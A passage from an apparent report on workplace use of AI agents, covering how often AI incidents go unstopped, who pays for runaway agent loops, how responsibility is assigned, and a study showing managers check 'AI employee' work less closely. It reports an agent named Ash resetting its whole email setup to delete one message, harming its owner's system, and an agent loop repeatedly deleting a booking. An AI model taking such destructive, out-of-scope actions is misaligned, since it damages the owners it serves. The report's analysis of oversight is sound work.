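Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Incidents that somebody stopped early may never have reached the collection, so people probably stop AI systems more often than this figure suggests. Where agentic systems could have been stopped but weren't, the missing element was usually technical. An office should therefore test its pause before it needs it.

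### Who pays and who answers for the result

In the nine-day exchange, a researcher who owned neither agent used up tokens belonging to the agents' owner. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility should fall on the owner, the person who set off the behavior or the organization that deployed the agents.

The employer usually pays for a runaway exchange, but the company still has to decide whose budget to charge. Charging an agent's owner gives people a reason to keep quiet about loops. It would usually be better to charge a common account and return the lost allowance, unless somebody started the loop on purpose or ignored an alarm. Staff time spent on the repair may well cost more than the tokens.

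Responsibility for the result is harder to assign. In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email. Ash had no tool for this, so it proposed resetting its entire email setup, and did so after the researcher agreed. Its owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues list those who might be responsible, including the person who asked, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who allowed the agent to run any command, and the company that trained the model.

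An office can settle much of this in advance by making people responsible for what they control. No one should be able to shift that responsibility to an agent. Owners are responsible for the instructions and permissions they give their agents, and people who make a request of someone else's agent are responsible for that request. The employer is responsible for the harness, and for loops that run through several owners' agents, because no single owner could have foreseen them.

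People do this more readily when a company presents its agents as staff. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University. Her team gave 1,261 managers and executives in HR and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The team told one randomly chosen group that an AI tool had written the documents, a second that the author was a human colleague named Alex, and a third that it was an AI team member named Alex-3.

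Across the 813 reliable responses, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But among managers whose companies already had AI employees, those who thought they were reviewing Alex-3's work checked it 16% less intensively than those who thought they were reviewing the AI tool's. They also relied more on additional reviews by others, and held themselves less responsible and the AI more so. One manager described how colleagues talked about errors by an agent they had named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

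*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of responsibility managers assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, while the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8. The article's published summary gives the drop in errors found as 18% rather than 16%, and omits that the effect was concentrated in one subgroup.

That subgroup was probably small. About 23% of the managers surveyed said their company lists AI agents on its organization chart. If the same was true of the 813, each of the three groups had about 60 such managers. The team also couldn't randomly assign companies to have AI employees, so companies that have them may differ in other ways. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that the label changes managers' behavior where it is already used, and gives little reason to expect the label alone to do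 harm elsewhere.

An office loses almost nothing by avoiding the label. After the loop in the office of three, "Chloe's agent kept deleting the booking" would be true, but nobody could act on it. Whoever writes up the incident should name the person who restored the old permissions and the person who will make sure it doesn't happen again.
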